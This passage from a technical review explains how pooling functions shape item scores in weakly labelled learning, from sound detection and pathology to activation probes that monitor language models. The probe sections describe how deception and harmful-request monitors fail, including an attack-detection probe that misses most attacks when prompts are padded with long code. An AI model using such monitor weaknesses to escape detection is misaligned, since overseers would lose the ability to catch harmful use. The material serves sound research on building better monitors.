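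Inserting alternative weights by hand doesn't undermine the terms either. In the running example, weights of 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 0 give terms of 0, 0.6, 1.6 and 0, which add up to the same output as the original terms but come from a different calculation. The second model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained is a more serious problem because it shows that training can produce different weights with nearly the same predictions. As with additive models under concurvity, the terms then describe one trained model and are weak evidence about the task.

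Mixing in the encoder remains a problem whichever number the explanation shows, including with sum, mean and max pooling. If the encoder has copied the evidence from "waste" into the vector of the next word, the weight, score, term and vector length can all point to the next word. An auditor has to delete "waste" from the text and rerun the whole model to find out that the decision depended on it.

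## How training under each pooling function shapes item scores

When only whole bags have labels, training compares the bag's output with the bag's label and has no correct value for each item's score. It passes the error back through the pooling function, which determines which item scores change and in which direction. The same encoder, trained on the same data, can therefore produce very different heat maps under different pooling functions.

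### Which items receive a gradient

Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, worked out these effects for sound event detection. The items are the frames of a recording, and $y_i$ is the predicted probability that a given sound, such as a car horn, is present in frame $i$. Pooling turns these into a probability $y$ for the whole recording. For a recording with label $t$, either 0 or 1, the training loss and its gradient are

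$$L = -t\log y - (1-t)\log(1-y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_i} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial y_i}.$$

The factor $\partial L/\partial y$ is $-1/y$ for a positive recording and $1/(1-y)$ for a negative one. It is the same for every frame in a recording, so any difference between frames comes from $\partial y/\partial y_i$. The table lists this gradient for each pooling function, with values for three frames that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The assumed attention weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

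| Pooling function | Output $y$ | Gradient $\partial y/\partial y_i$ | Output for 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $\max_i y_i$ | 1 for the top frame, 0 for the rest | 0.90 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$ | $\frac{1}{n}$ | 0.53 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Linear softmax | $\frac{\sum_i y_i^2}{\sum_i y_i}$ | $\frac{2y_i - y}{\sum_j y_j}$ | 0.69 | 0.70, 0.20, −0.18 |
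| Exponential softmax | $\frac{\sum_i y_i e^{y_i}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}$ | $\frac{(1 - y + y_i)\,e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$ | 0.62 | 0.59, 0.27, 0.13 |
| Attention | $\frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$ | $\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$ | 0.71 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |

In a positive recording, training raises the scores with positive gradients and lowers those with negative gradients. In a negative recording, it does the reverse.

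Under max pooling, only the top frame receives a gradient. If a horn sounds three times, training raises the score of the clearest occurrence and gives no direct signal about the other two. Their scores can still rise, because all frames share one network and updates from the top frame also change the scores of similar frames. But a low score under max pooling may only mean that training never pushed it up.

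Mean pooling has the opposite problem, because training raises the scores of all frames in a positive recording equally, including the silent ones. Sum pooling behaves similarly. If the model adds logits and converts the total into a probability $p$, the gradient of the loss is $p - t$ for every item. In both cases, the model has to learn from other recordings to distinguish the horn from its background. Street noise also occurs in recordings without a horn, where training pushes its score back down. A sound that occurs only alongside the horn gets no such correction, so it can also end up with a high score.

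Linear softmax uses each score as its own weight. For the three frames, the squared scores add up to 1.10 and the scores to 1.6, so the output is 1.10/1.6, or 0.69. The output's gradient is positive for scores above half the output, here 0.34, and negative for scores below it. Training on a positive recording therefore raises 0.9 and 0.5 and lowers 0.2, and repeated training drives the scores towards 1 and 0. Training on a negative recording lowers the two high scores and at first raises the 0.2. That rise is temporary because the threshold falls with the output, and Wang and colleagues argue that all the scores eventually reach zero.

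The pull towards the extremes helps in deciding which frames contain the sound, but it makes the sizes of the scores harder to interpret. A gap between 0.98 and 0.02 is partly due to this pull. A real but faint horn that starts with a score of 0.2, next to a loud one at 0.9, may end up near zero.

Exponential softmax never lowers a score in a positive recording, but it gives smaller gradients to lower scores. Since the scores lie between 0 and 1, the largest weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest, so this function stays fairly close to the mean.

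### Attention in negative bags

With attention pooling, training adjusts the weights as well as the scores. The gradient with respect to an unnormalised weight is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w_i} = \frac{y_i - y}{\sum_j w_j} ,$$

which is positive for frames that score above the output. In a positive recording, these frames gain weight, as intended. In a negative recording, training has to lower the output, and it can do so by moving weight to the frames with the lowest scores.

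Suppose that the three frames in the table come from a recording without a horn, so the score of 0.9 is a mistake. If the attention weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, the output falls from 0.71 to 0.28 even though no frame score has changed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the mistaken score also falls, from 2.1 to 0.07, whereas under max pooling it would be 10. The output now looks nearly correct, but training barely corrects the score of 0.9.

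Wang and colleagues found this in a recording of speech and bicycle noise. All five of their models correctly predicted that it contained no bus. But the attention model put most of its weight around 8.2 seconds, where the bus scores were low, and gave high bus scores to frames between 4 and 6 seconds. A display of its frame scores would have shown a bus, contradicting the model's prediction for the whole recording. Wang and colleagues suggest requiring frames with higher scores to have higher weights, as the two softmax functions do automatically. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) warns that attention weights without such a constraint can lead to degenerate solutions.

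### Similar recording labels, different frame scores

Wang and colleagues tested the theory on data from the DCASE 2017 challenge, a sound detection competition covering 17 vehicle and warning sounds. The training set consisted of 50,030 ten-second recordings from YouTube videos, with labels only for each recording as a whole. The 488 test recordings also had labels for when each sound started and stopped. The network produced ten frame scores per second for each sound, and only the pooling function varied.

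The table separates tagging, which is deciding whether a sound occurs in a recording, from localization, which is finding the one-second segments where it occurs. The error rate is the number of missed, falsely detected and misidentified sounds divided by the number of true ones, so a system that detected nothing would have a rate of 100%.

| | Max | Mean | Linear softmax | Exponential softmax | Attention |
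|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging F1 (%) | 45.3 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 | 49.2 |
| Localization recall (%) | 27.7 | 48.5 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 44.2 |
| Localization precision (%) | 49.0 | 36.0 | 45.6 | 38.2 | 36.8 |
| False positive segments | 1,253 | 3,758 | 2,187 | 3,437 | 3,309 |
| Localization F1 (%) | 35.4 | 41.3 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 40.1 |
| Localization error rate (%) | 84.7 | 105.9 | 84.3 | 100.6 | 102.5 |

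The errors are what we would expect from the gradients. Max pooling missed most of the segments that contained a sound, while mean pooling found far more of them but had three times as many false positives. Tagging F1 is a poor guide to these errors, because mean pooling had the highest tagging F1 but also the most false positives of any pooling function.

Some of those false positives may come from the threshold. Wang and colleagues tuned one threshold per sound on the recording-level output and applied it to the segments too. Suppose a horn sounds in a tenth of a recording's frames, and those frames score 1 while all others score 0. The mean is 0.1, so the threshold has to be below 0.1 to detect the horn, and any segment that scores 0.15 in another recording then counts as a horn too. A separate threshold for segments might have removed many of these errors.

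They repeated the comparison on Audio Set, a collection of over two million recordings with labels for 527 sounds, and tested localization on the DCASE recordings without further training. Linear softmax again had the lowest error rate, 78.9%, compared with 81.5% for max, 92.0% for attention and 101.8% for mean. But its localization F1 was no longer the highest, at 45.4% compared with 46.8% for mean pooling. Its advantage therefore depends on how much false positives matter.

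Later results also favor linear softmax, but less strongly than the original table does. He, Shen and Zhang (2019), in *Hierarchical Pooling Structure for Weakly Labeled Sound Event Detection*, compared it with exponential softmax and attention on the same challenge. Linear softmax had the best F1 and error rate on both the development and the evaluation recordings. The theory predicts that attention will have lower precision than linear softmax. Its precision was lower on the evaluation recordings (46.1% against 53.4%) but higher on the development recordings (44.7% against 39.0%).

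The margins were also small compared with the variation between runs. On the evaluation recordings, the error rates were 0.76 for linear softmax and 0.79 for attention. In an erratum, He and colleagues report five runs of a variant of their attention system, with error rates from 0.78 to 0.85.

*Joint Analysis of Acoustic Scenes and Sound Events with Weakly Labeled Data* (Tsubaki, Imoto and Ono, 2022) compared pooling functions on everyday sounds, averaging ten runs for each, but did not test linear softmax. Attention had the highest F1 averaged over sound types, at 15.19%, but max was close at 15.04% and mean at 14.67%. Max did better on short sounds such as typing, and mean did slightly better than max on long ones such as a passing truck. Training also copied each recording's label onto all of its frames and gave the loss on these frame labels more weight than the loss on the pooled output,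 which may be why the pooling function made so little difference.

*Fundamentals of Data-Driven Approaches to Acoustic Signal Detection, Filtering, and Transformation* (2025) still describes linear softmax as widely used and explains that it moves the scores towards 0 and 1. But *Towards Weakly Supervised Text-to-Audio Grounding* (2024) cautions that linear softmax may not work as well for finding the part of a recording that a phrase describes, because the queries are free text and the loss is different.

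### Noisy-or: the right formula with the wrong scores

If each $y_i$ really is the probability that a frame contains the sound, and the frames are independent, the probability that at least one of them does is

$$y = 1 - \prod_i (1 - y_i) .$$

This function, noisy-or pooling, follows from the standard assumption of multiple instance learning more directly than any other function here, and it gives every frame a gradient. Yet in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), Wang, Li and Metze found that a network with max pooling learned to localize sounds and one with noisy-or did not.

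They trained speech recognisers on 206 hours of talks, telling the network only which of 39 speech sounds occurred in each utterance. A standard system that also knew the order of the sounds had an error rate of 14.9%. With max pooling the error rate was 40.7%, which is respectable given how little information the network had. With noisy-or it was 91.5%, and most of the predictions were blank.

One reason is that noisy-or tolerates misses. In an utterance of 130 frames, the network gave one speech sound a probability of about 0.02 throughout. The pooled output was $1 - 0.98^{130} = 0.93$, so the utterance counted as correct although no frame came close to detecting the sound. The gradient of noisy-or is

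$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial y_i} = \frac{1-y}{1-y_i} ,$$

and in a positive bag the loss therefore pushes each of these frames upwards with a strength of only 0.08. Under max pooling, the top frame would get a push of $1/0.02 = 50$.

Noisy-or also penalizes false alarms heavily. A mistaken detection usually spans several neighbouring frames, which the formula treats as independent errors. In one example, the max-pooled network wrongly detected a sound with probability above 0.999 for seven frames, which produced a loss of about 15.5. Noisy-or would have counted each frame separately, producing a loss of at least 48. The network can avoid such losses by keeping all its scores low.

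Taking logarithms turns noisy-or into sum pooling:

$$-\log(1-y) = \sum_i -\log(1-y_i) .$$

Each frame therefore has an exact term, and in the utterance above the 130 terms of 0.02 add up to 2.63, which corresponds to 0.93. The terms describe the calculation correctly, but they are almost no help in locating the sound, because an exact decomposition does not guarantee that training has put the evidence in the right items.

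On the DCASE recordings, max and noisy-or pooling performed almost equally well at tagging, with F1 scores of 50.1% and 49.6%. The noisy-or frame scores roughly followed the right pattern but were far too small, so Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds for both functions on the test set. Even then, localization F1 was 40.9% for noisy-or and 45.8% for max, so the scale of the noisy-or scores does not fully explain its weaker localization. According to Wang and colleagues, noisy-or tolerates misses and is therefore limited to small bags, where a few tiny probabilities cannot add up to a confident detection.

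### Learning scores and weights together

With attention pooling, an item's score and weight each affect how training changes the other. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, analysed this interaction in a simple classifier that pools word vectors $h_i$. Each word has a score $s_i = h_i \cdot W$, which they call its polarity, and a raw attention number $r_i = h_i \cdot V / \lambda$. Training sets the vectors $W$, $V$ and $h_i$, while the researcher chooses the scaling factor $\lambda$.

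Let $t$ be 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one, $\beta$ the probability that the model gives to the wrong label, and $y = \sum_i a_i s_i$ the text's output. For a single text, training pushes the two numbers in proportion to

$$t\,\beta\,a_i \quad \text{for the score } s_i, \qquad t\,\beta\,a_i\,(s_i - y) \quad \text{for the raw attention number } r_i .$$

Most training updates to a word's score raise it if the word occurs mainly in positive texts and lower it if the word occurs mainly in negative texts. If the word is equally common in both, the updates cancel. Once the scores have separated, the attention numbers change too. A positive word in a positive text gains attention because it scores above $y$. A negative word in a negative text also gains attention, because it scores below $y$ and $t$ is −1.

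The same rule caused trouble in sound detection, where weight also moved to the lowest scores in negative bags. Low scores are evidence in a negative film review, because the review contains words that make it negative. But no frame proves that a recording has no bus in it, so moving weight to low-scoring frames only hides mistakes in the other frames.

Experiments on three two-class datasets confirmed the analysis for $\lambda = 10$. Words typical of either class had scores with the correct sign and received more attention than neutral words. With $\lambda = 100$, on sentences from film reviews, positive words had lower attention values than neutral ones. Accuracy hardly changed, at 81.2% compared with 82.2%, because the weights were nearly equal and the model worked like mean pooling with larger word scores. The word scores in that model were still informative, but displaying its attention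 weights would have been misleading. With $\lambda = 0.001$, tiny differences could give one word almost all the weight, and accuracy fell to 55.3%.

Sun and Lu show results from one run per model but report similar patterns from other random starting points. Their analysis assumes that each word clearly belongs to one class or to neither, so it describes obvious cue words better than it describes words whose meaning depends on context.

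Other theoretical work finds a similar order of learning. According to *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021), models first learn about individual words from the labels they occur with, and this knowledge then drives the learning of attention. The paper offers this as an explanation of why attention weights often correlate with gradients. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) derives how attention comes to favour the few tokens that carry a signal. The output weights are again learned first, partly because the attention parameters are set to start close to zero.

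If scores usually develop before attention weights, an early mistake can persist. A scanning artefact that happens to get a high score in the first few passes through the data will receive more attention weight, which then gives it a larger share of later updates.

*EM-based iterations for multiple instance learning on a query-value model* (2026) studies a model in which one learned vector selects a single item from the bag and another computes its value. This is attention pooling with infinitely sharp weights. As with max pooling, only one item determines the output, but it need not be the item with the highest value. Training does not directly correct the values of unselected items.

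### Concentration on a few items

An item with very little weight receives almost no gradient on either its score or its attention number, since both gradients contain the factor $a_i$. Items that gain high weights early in training can therefore keep them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, measured the resulting concentration of weight on three collections of slides. In a standard attention model, the ten patches with the highest weights held more than 85% of the total weight. Yet 129 of the 155 tumour slides in Camelyon16 contain between 10 and 20,000 cancerous patches.

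Most of those patches had almost no influence on the output, so a low weight is poor evidence that a patch is healthy. On one slide, the tumour patches formed two visually distinct groups, and the model attended mainly to one of them. On healthy slides, it attended to particular tissues such as fat, which could lead a viewer to think that only the fat was normal.

ACMIL uses several attention networks and penalises them for attending to the same patches. During training it also randomly sets some of the ten highest attention weights to zero, which forces the model to use other patches. On Camelyon16, this masking alone reduced the top ten patches' share of the attention from 87% to 60%. With an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, the full method raised the classification AUC on that dataset from 0.790 to 0.841, but the score for locating tumours rose only from 0.399 to 0.423. Spreading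 the attention therefore helped classification without making the attention map much more accurate.

*ASMIL* (Ye, Hamidi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the concentration to the exponential in the attention formula. If two patches have raw numbers of 8 and 5, the first gets 20 times the weight of the second. Replacing the exponential with a sigmoid reduces the ratio to 1.006 because the sigmoid is nearly flat for large inputs. Patches with clearly negative numbers still get little weight. Using the sigmoid directly makes the gradients vanish, so ASMIL applies it to a slowly changing copy of the attention network and trains the main network to imitate that copy.

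More recently, attention weights on a given slide were found to keep shifting from one pass through the training data to the next, in four attention methods on two slide collections. A heat map of those weights therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

A model can also classify bags accurately while its weights highlight the wrong items. *Sm* (2024) compared the attention values of several slide models with the true patch labels in Camelyon16. Two models gave low values to cancerous and healthy patches alike, and another gave high values to both.

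Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026), in *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, tested this on CT scans totalling more than four million slices. They compared the learned weights with a fixed bell curve centred on the middle slice, which ignores the image. The table gives the AUC for finding the diseased slices within positive scans.

| Scans | Standard attention | Fixed bell curve | Attention trained with Normal Guidance |
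|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.736 | 0.850 | 0.871 |
| Chest | 0.558 | 0.780 | 0.866 |
| Abdomen | 0.526 | 0.573 | 0.663 |

Normal Guidance adds a penalty that encourages the weights to form a bell curve, whose centre and width can vary between scans. It located disease considerably better but changed the AUC for whole scans by at most 0.014. The scan labels therefore did little to favour the better weights. The improvement came from the anatomical assumption that diseased slices tend to lie next to each other. The comparison leaves out negative scans because there is no agreed standard for what attention should look like when there is nothing to find. The problem that Wang and colleagues identified in negative recordings remains open.

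### Variation between training runs

Training results also depend on the random starting values and the order of the data. In *Reducing Variability of Multiple Instance Learning Methods for Digital Pathology*, Mammadov, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2025) trained each slide model from ten starting points, keeping the patch encoder fixed. On Camelyon16, the AUC ranged from 0.758 to 0.907 for max pooling and from 0.764 to 0.907 for attention. On a breast-tissue collection, it ranged from 0.508 to 0.743 for max pooling and from 0.735 to 0.833 for attention.

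These figures are for slides rather than patches. But under max pooling a slide's output is its highest patch score, so two runs can differ this much in AUC only if their top patch scores differ. With attention pooling, the difference could come from the scores, the weights or both.

Models with similar accuracy can produce different scores, as Wiegreffe and Pinter showed for attention weights by retraining models. The same can happen under concurvity in additive models. In Harvey and colleagues' CT study, the AUC of standard attention varied more across three runs for locating disease than for classifying whole scans. The standard deviations were 0.052 and 0.009 for head scans, and 0.086 and 0.017 for chest scans. Each run also used a different data split, so chance in training accounts for only part of this variation. With Normal Guidance, the standard deviations for localization fell to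 0.002 for head scans and 0.005 for chest scans, which suggests that the labels alone had only loosely constrained the weights.

Mammadov and colleagues reduced the variation by briefly training ten copies of the model, averaging the parameters of the best three, and continuing training from that average. For max pooling on Camelyon16, the standard deviation of the AUC fell from 0.043 to 0.008. They did not test whether the patch scores also became more stable.

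Some properties of an explanation are more stable than others. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps can change with the random seed, but finds that correlations based on the rank order of image regions remained stable. *AtomEx* (2026) trained three versions of a model that imitates an image classifier by adding up scores for groups of image regions. Each version agreed with the classifier on at least 97% of cases, with both classes weighted equally. Most groups with positive scores had a counterpart in the other versions, always with the same sign. The groups were nearly identical for school buses. For beagles, two versions marked much the same part of the dog as evidence but divided it differently, and only one of them had a separate group for the muzzle.

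## Per-token scores in language models

A language model represents each token of a text as an activation, a vector of numbers that it recomputes in every layer. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. It usually scores each token and then pools the scores into one prediction about the text, such as whether a request is dangerous. Here the language model is the encoder, the tokens are the items, and only whole texts have labels.

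Probes are attractive mainly because they need little computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of a separate language model doing the same job, because the monitored model had already produced the activations.

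Displaying the token scores also takes almost no extra work. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built an interface that scores every token of a pasted conversation so that users can look for the passage that led to a verdict. The pooling method determines whether the highest-scoring tokens are that passage.

### Six ways to pool token scores

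Suppose a text has $n$ tokens with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$. The probe learns a vector $\theta$ and gives token $i$ the score $s_i = \theta^\top h_i$. McKenzie and colleagues compared six pooling functions. The table applies them to four tokens that score 6, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, and shows how much the output falls if one token is removed and the others keep their activations.

| Pooling | Formula | Output | Removal effects |
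|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | 3 | 1, 0, −0.33, −0.67 |
| Max | $\max_i s_i$ | 6 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| Last token | $s_n$ | 1 | 0, 0, 0, −1 |
| Softmax | $\frac{\sum_i e^{s_i/\varphi}\, s_i}{\sum_i e^{s_i/\varphi}}$ | 3.77 | 1.63, −0.23, −0.41, −0.51 |
| Attention | $\frac{\sum_i e^{q^\top h_i}\, s_i}{\sum_i e^{q^\top h_i}}$ | 2.2 | 0.42, 0.20, −0.09, −0.80 |
| Max of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$ | 4.5 | 2, 0.5, 0, 0 |

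The softmax row uses $\varphi = 5$, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The attention row uses the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from the earlier example. A real probe computes its weights using a second learned vector, $q$. The last row uses windows of two tokens, while the actual probe used 40.

With mean pooling, a highlighted token raises the output only if it scores above the text's average. In a long text, each token has so little weight that deleting any one barely changes the mean. With max pooling, only deleting the highest-scoring token lowers the output, although tokens with the next-highest scores can also have positive Shapley values.

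A heat map is least informative for a last-token probe, because it scores earlier tokens with a probe trained only on final ones. Earlier tokens can affect the text's score only by changing the last token's activation.

The softmax probe computes each token's weight from its score. A small $\varphi$ brings the output close to the maximum score (with $\varphi = 1$ it would be 5.76), and a large $\varphi$ brings it close to the mean. A high-scoring token therefore affects the output through both its score and its weight. But the token scored 3 has a negative removal effect, because removing it would raise the output to 4.

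An attention probe gives each token a score and an attention weight, and McKenzie and colleagues display both. In one of their examples, "jammer" had the highest score, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention weights, so the probe classified the request as low-stakes. A map of the scores alone would have highlighted "jammer", even though it received little weight in the pooling. Deleting "research" or "purposes" would raise the probe's output.

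With rolling means, a highlight applies to a phrase, and the order of the tokens matters. Deleting a token also makes its neighbours adjacent. If three tokens score 6, 0 and 6 and the window holds two tokens, the output is 3, but deleting the middle token raises it to 6. The middle token therefore has a removal effect of −3 despite its score of zero, although replacing it with another token that scores zero would leave the output unchanged.

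McKenzie and colleagues trained each of the six probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six other datasets. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUC on the development data, and softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Mean pooling did best when there were few training examples. The last-token probe did poorly throughout.

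McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens, and only the three leading probes take all of them into account. The two max-based probes nearly matched those three on one set of medical texts, where a few specific words may have been enough to judge the stakes.

### Scores that contain the context

The removal effects in the table cover only the pooling step. As in the text classifiers with recurrent encoders, a token's score is not the contribution of that word alone, because each activation also carries information from other tokens (here, all the earlier ones).

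Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes show that much of a score can come from text outside the scored words. Each training pair contained the same words, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", after an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probes scored only those shared words. With mean pooling, they separated the honest and deceptive versions of new sentences with an AUC of 1.000. In a second test, the same answer about a T-shirt was honest or deceptive depending on what the model had been told about the fabric. Mean pooling reached an AUC of at least 0.974 on such cases.

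The scored words were the same, so every difference in their scores came from the earlier text. A heat map could colour "Pluto" as deceptive and leave the instruction uncoloured, even though changing the instruction would reverse the verdict and changing the planet might not.

McKenzie and colleagues ran a more direct check on a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. Their attention probe classified the message as high-stakes, and deleting the word "emergency" reversed the classification. This shows that the classification depended on the word, but not that the word's own score was responsible.

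Suppose four tokens score 1, 6, 5 and 4 under mean pooling, so the output is 4. Removing the second token's score and keeping the others unchanged gives an average of 3.33, a fall of 0.67. But if deleting the word from the text also lowers the two later scores to 1 and 0, the output falls to 0.67. That is a fall of 3.33, five times the fall calculated from the heat map and the pooling formula. The fall could also be smaller than calculated if the later tokens' scores rose.

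### Long inputs in the Gemini study

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect when someone asks Google's language model Gemini for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set the decision thresholds on short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with computer code. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

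Their attention probe first passes each activation through a small network, giving a vector $y_j$ for token $j$, and then adds up several attention-weighted averages, called heads. Their alternative, MultiMax, replaces each average with a hard maximum:

$$\sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}\,(v_h^\top y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h^\top y_j}} \qquad \text{becomes} \qquad \sum_h \max_j\, v_h^\top y_j .$$

Kramár and colleagues found that the attention probe missed 87.88% of attacks in long prompts, compared with 9.98% in short ones, and raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts. These results contradict their statement that attention weighting triggers too often on long inputs.

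| Probe | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
| Attention in training, hard max in use | 43.97% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Hard max in training and use | 7.76% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 1.23% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 2.38% |

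Dilution explains the misses. Suppose a dangerous request has 100 tokens that score 5, each with 20 times the attention weight of an ordinary token, and ordinary tokens score −1. With 100 ordinary tokens, the request gets 95% of the attention and the output is 4.71. With 899,900, it gets 0.2% and the output is −0.99. In the longer input, the request would still be the brightest part of a heat map of scores, but deleting it would barely change the output. Kramár and colleagues give avoiding dilution as a reason for using the hard maximum.

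The maximum has the reverse problem, because every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt would trigger the probe 0.1% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 59% of the time at 900,000 tokens.

Training with attention and switching to the hard maximum only afterward probably made this worse. As in the sound recordings, an attention model can give a mistakenly high score little weight, so the score has little effect until the weights are removed. Training with the maximum from the start cut false alarms from 43.97% to 7.76%, but a version with 20 heads still gave false alarms on 82.14% of long harmless prompts.

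Under MultiMax, each head has its own highest-scoring token. Deleting a token lowers the output by its lead over the second-highest token, added up across the heads where it scores highest. If it doesn't score highest in any head, deleting it has no effect. A highlight should therefore show the head and the size of the lead.

The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and outputs the highest average. A million tokens of code elsewhere in the input cannot dilute a window's average, but a single high score is diluted by its neighbours' scores unless its token holds most of the attention in the window. Deleting a token can change the output only if it changes the highest-scoring window or creates a higher-scoring one.

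Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for further work. It reliably beat plain attention when they resampled their training runs, but it did not differ significantly from two other new designs. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a different weighting could change the ranking.

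The advantage of windows also depends on the shift from short to long inputs. On 12 ordinary classification datasets without such a shift, plain attention had a median AUC of 0.975, and attention probes with hard maxima had 0.969.

### Different tasks, different winners

Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their linear classifiers were logistic regression and the difference between the average activations of the two classes. The table gives the AUC on texts unlike the training data. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false claim.

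| Behaviour | Classifier | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression | 0.571 | 0.722 | 0.685 |
| Deception | Difference of means | 0.696 | 0.679 | – |
| High stakes | Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| High stakes | Difference of means | 0.687 | 0.737 | – |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| Sycophancy | Difference of means | 0.879 | 0.802 | – |

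Mean pooling worked best for deception and high stakes, while the last token worked best for sycophancy. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the final answer, such as "Germany" or "Kyrgyzstan" as the location of Bishkek. Averaging over the shared words diluted that difference. In one example, the attention probe placed 0.38 of its weight on the token that repeated the user's answer. The last token's advantage may therefore come more from the template than from sycophancy itself. For deception, the best pooling method also depended on the classifier.

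A different weakness appears when harmless texts contain alarming words. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, argue that softmax and hard-max pooling depend on a few high-scoring tokens and so raise false alarms in legitimate discussions of biology and chemistry. Their probe averages the scores in every window of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows:

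$$\bar{s}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}, \qquad y = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t \in \text{top 8}} \bar{s}_t .$$

The pooling rule is meant to require several pieces of evidence, but its windows overlap. If one token scores 160 and the rest score 0, the 16 windows containing that token each average 10. The output is also 10, the same as if the probe had used only the highest window. The pooling rule alone therefore does not prevent a verdict based on one token. He and colleagues also penalise uneven window scores on harmless texts during training, which discourages such spikes more directly.

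A token that lies in all eight selected windows adds 1/16 of its score to the output, while a token in only one of them adds 1/128. Two tokens with the same score can therefore differ eightfold in their contributions.

He and colleagues measured performance at low false-alarm rates, on a scale where 100 is perfect. With Llama 3.1 and harmless chemistry chats as the negative examples, their probe scored 68.0, compared with 65.8 for softmax, 52.3 for attention and 30.6 for the mean. On general high-stakes data, the ranking varied by dataset. Softmax led on one collection of chatbot conversations with 77.5, attention led on medical transcripts with 90.3, and the mean led on doctor–patient dialogues with 98.4. Those conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the chemical and biological ones.

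The best pooling method for detecting a concept may also differ from the best one for measuring how much of it is present. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) classified sentences from company reports and news. Last-token pooling was most accurate for environmental topics (95.1%), while max pooling was most accurate for social topics (92.2%) and corporate governance (86.4%). They pooled the activation vectors before classifying them, so max pooling could combine coordinates from different tokens, and these results include no per-token scores.

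They then built ten-sentence paragraphs in which the number of sentences on a topic varied. The rank correlation between the probe's output and that number was between 0.82 and 0.93 with mean pooling, and between 0.61 and 0.89 with whichever pooling method was most accurate in validation. This is expected of a mean, which measures a proportion. Because every paragraph had ten sentences, the test cannot show whether the output would track the number or the proportion in texts of different lengths.

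### From token scores to citations

Token scores can also determine which documents an answer cites. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) introduces LoDIT, a method for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. LoDIT marks each document in the prompt with a label such as "AA" or "BB". For each answer token the model generates, it uses the logit of each label as the corresponding document's score. It then pools these scores over each sentence of the answer.

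LoDIT cites a document if the document scores above 3 on more than 75% of the sentence's tokens. Albarede and colleagues compared this rule with citing a document if its highest or average score exceeds a threshold. The table shows results for their best way of marking documents. The measure averages the quality of the answers, the citations and the decisions to refuse a question.

| Question set | Share of tokens | Max | Average |
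|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, ambiguous questions | 70.86 | 67.76 | 69.31 |
| QAMPARI, questions with lists as answers | 47.60 | 47.27 | 45.55 |
| ELI5, open-ended questions | 48.94 | 46.65 | 46.98 |

The max did worst on two of the three sets, and the average did worst on the third. With labels before every word of a document, the max fell much further behind on ASQA, scoring 55.01 to the share rule's 68.05. Under the max, a single stray token is enough for a citation, whereas the share rule needs most of the sentence.

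The share rule discards the sizes of the scores. If eight of ten tokens score 3.1 and two score 0, LoDIT cites the document, although the average is only 2.48. If seven score 10 and three score 2.9, LoDIT does not cite it, although the average is 7.87. Each highlighted token counts equally, and deleting one changes the citation decision only if it moves the share across 75%.

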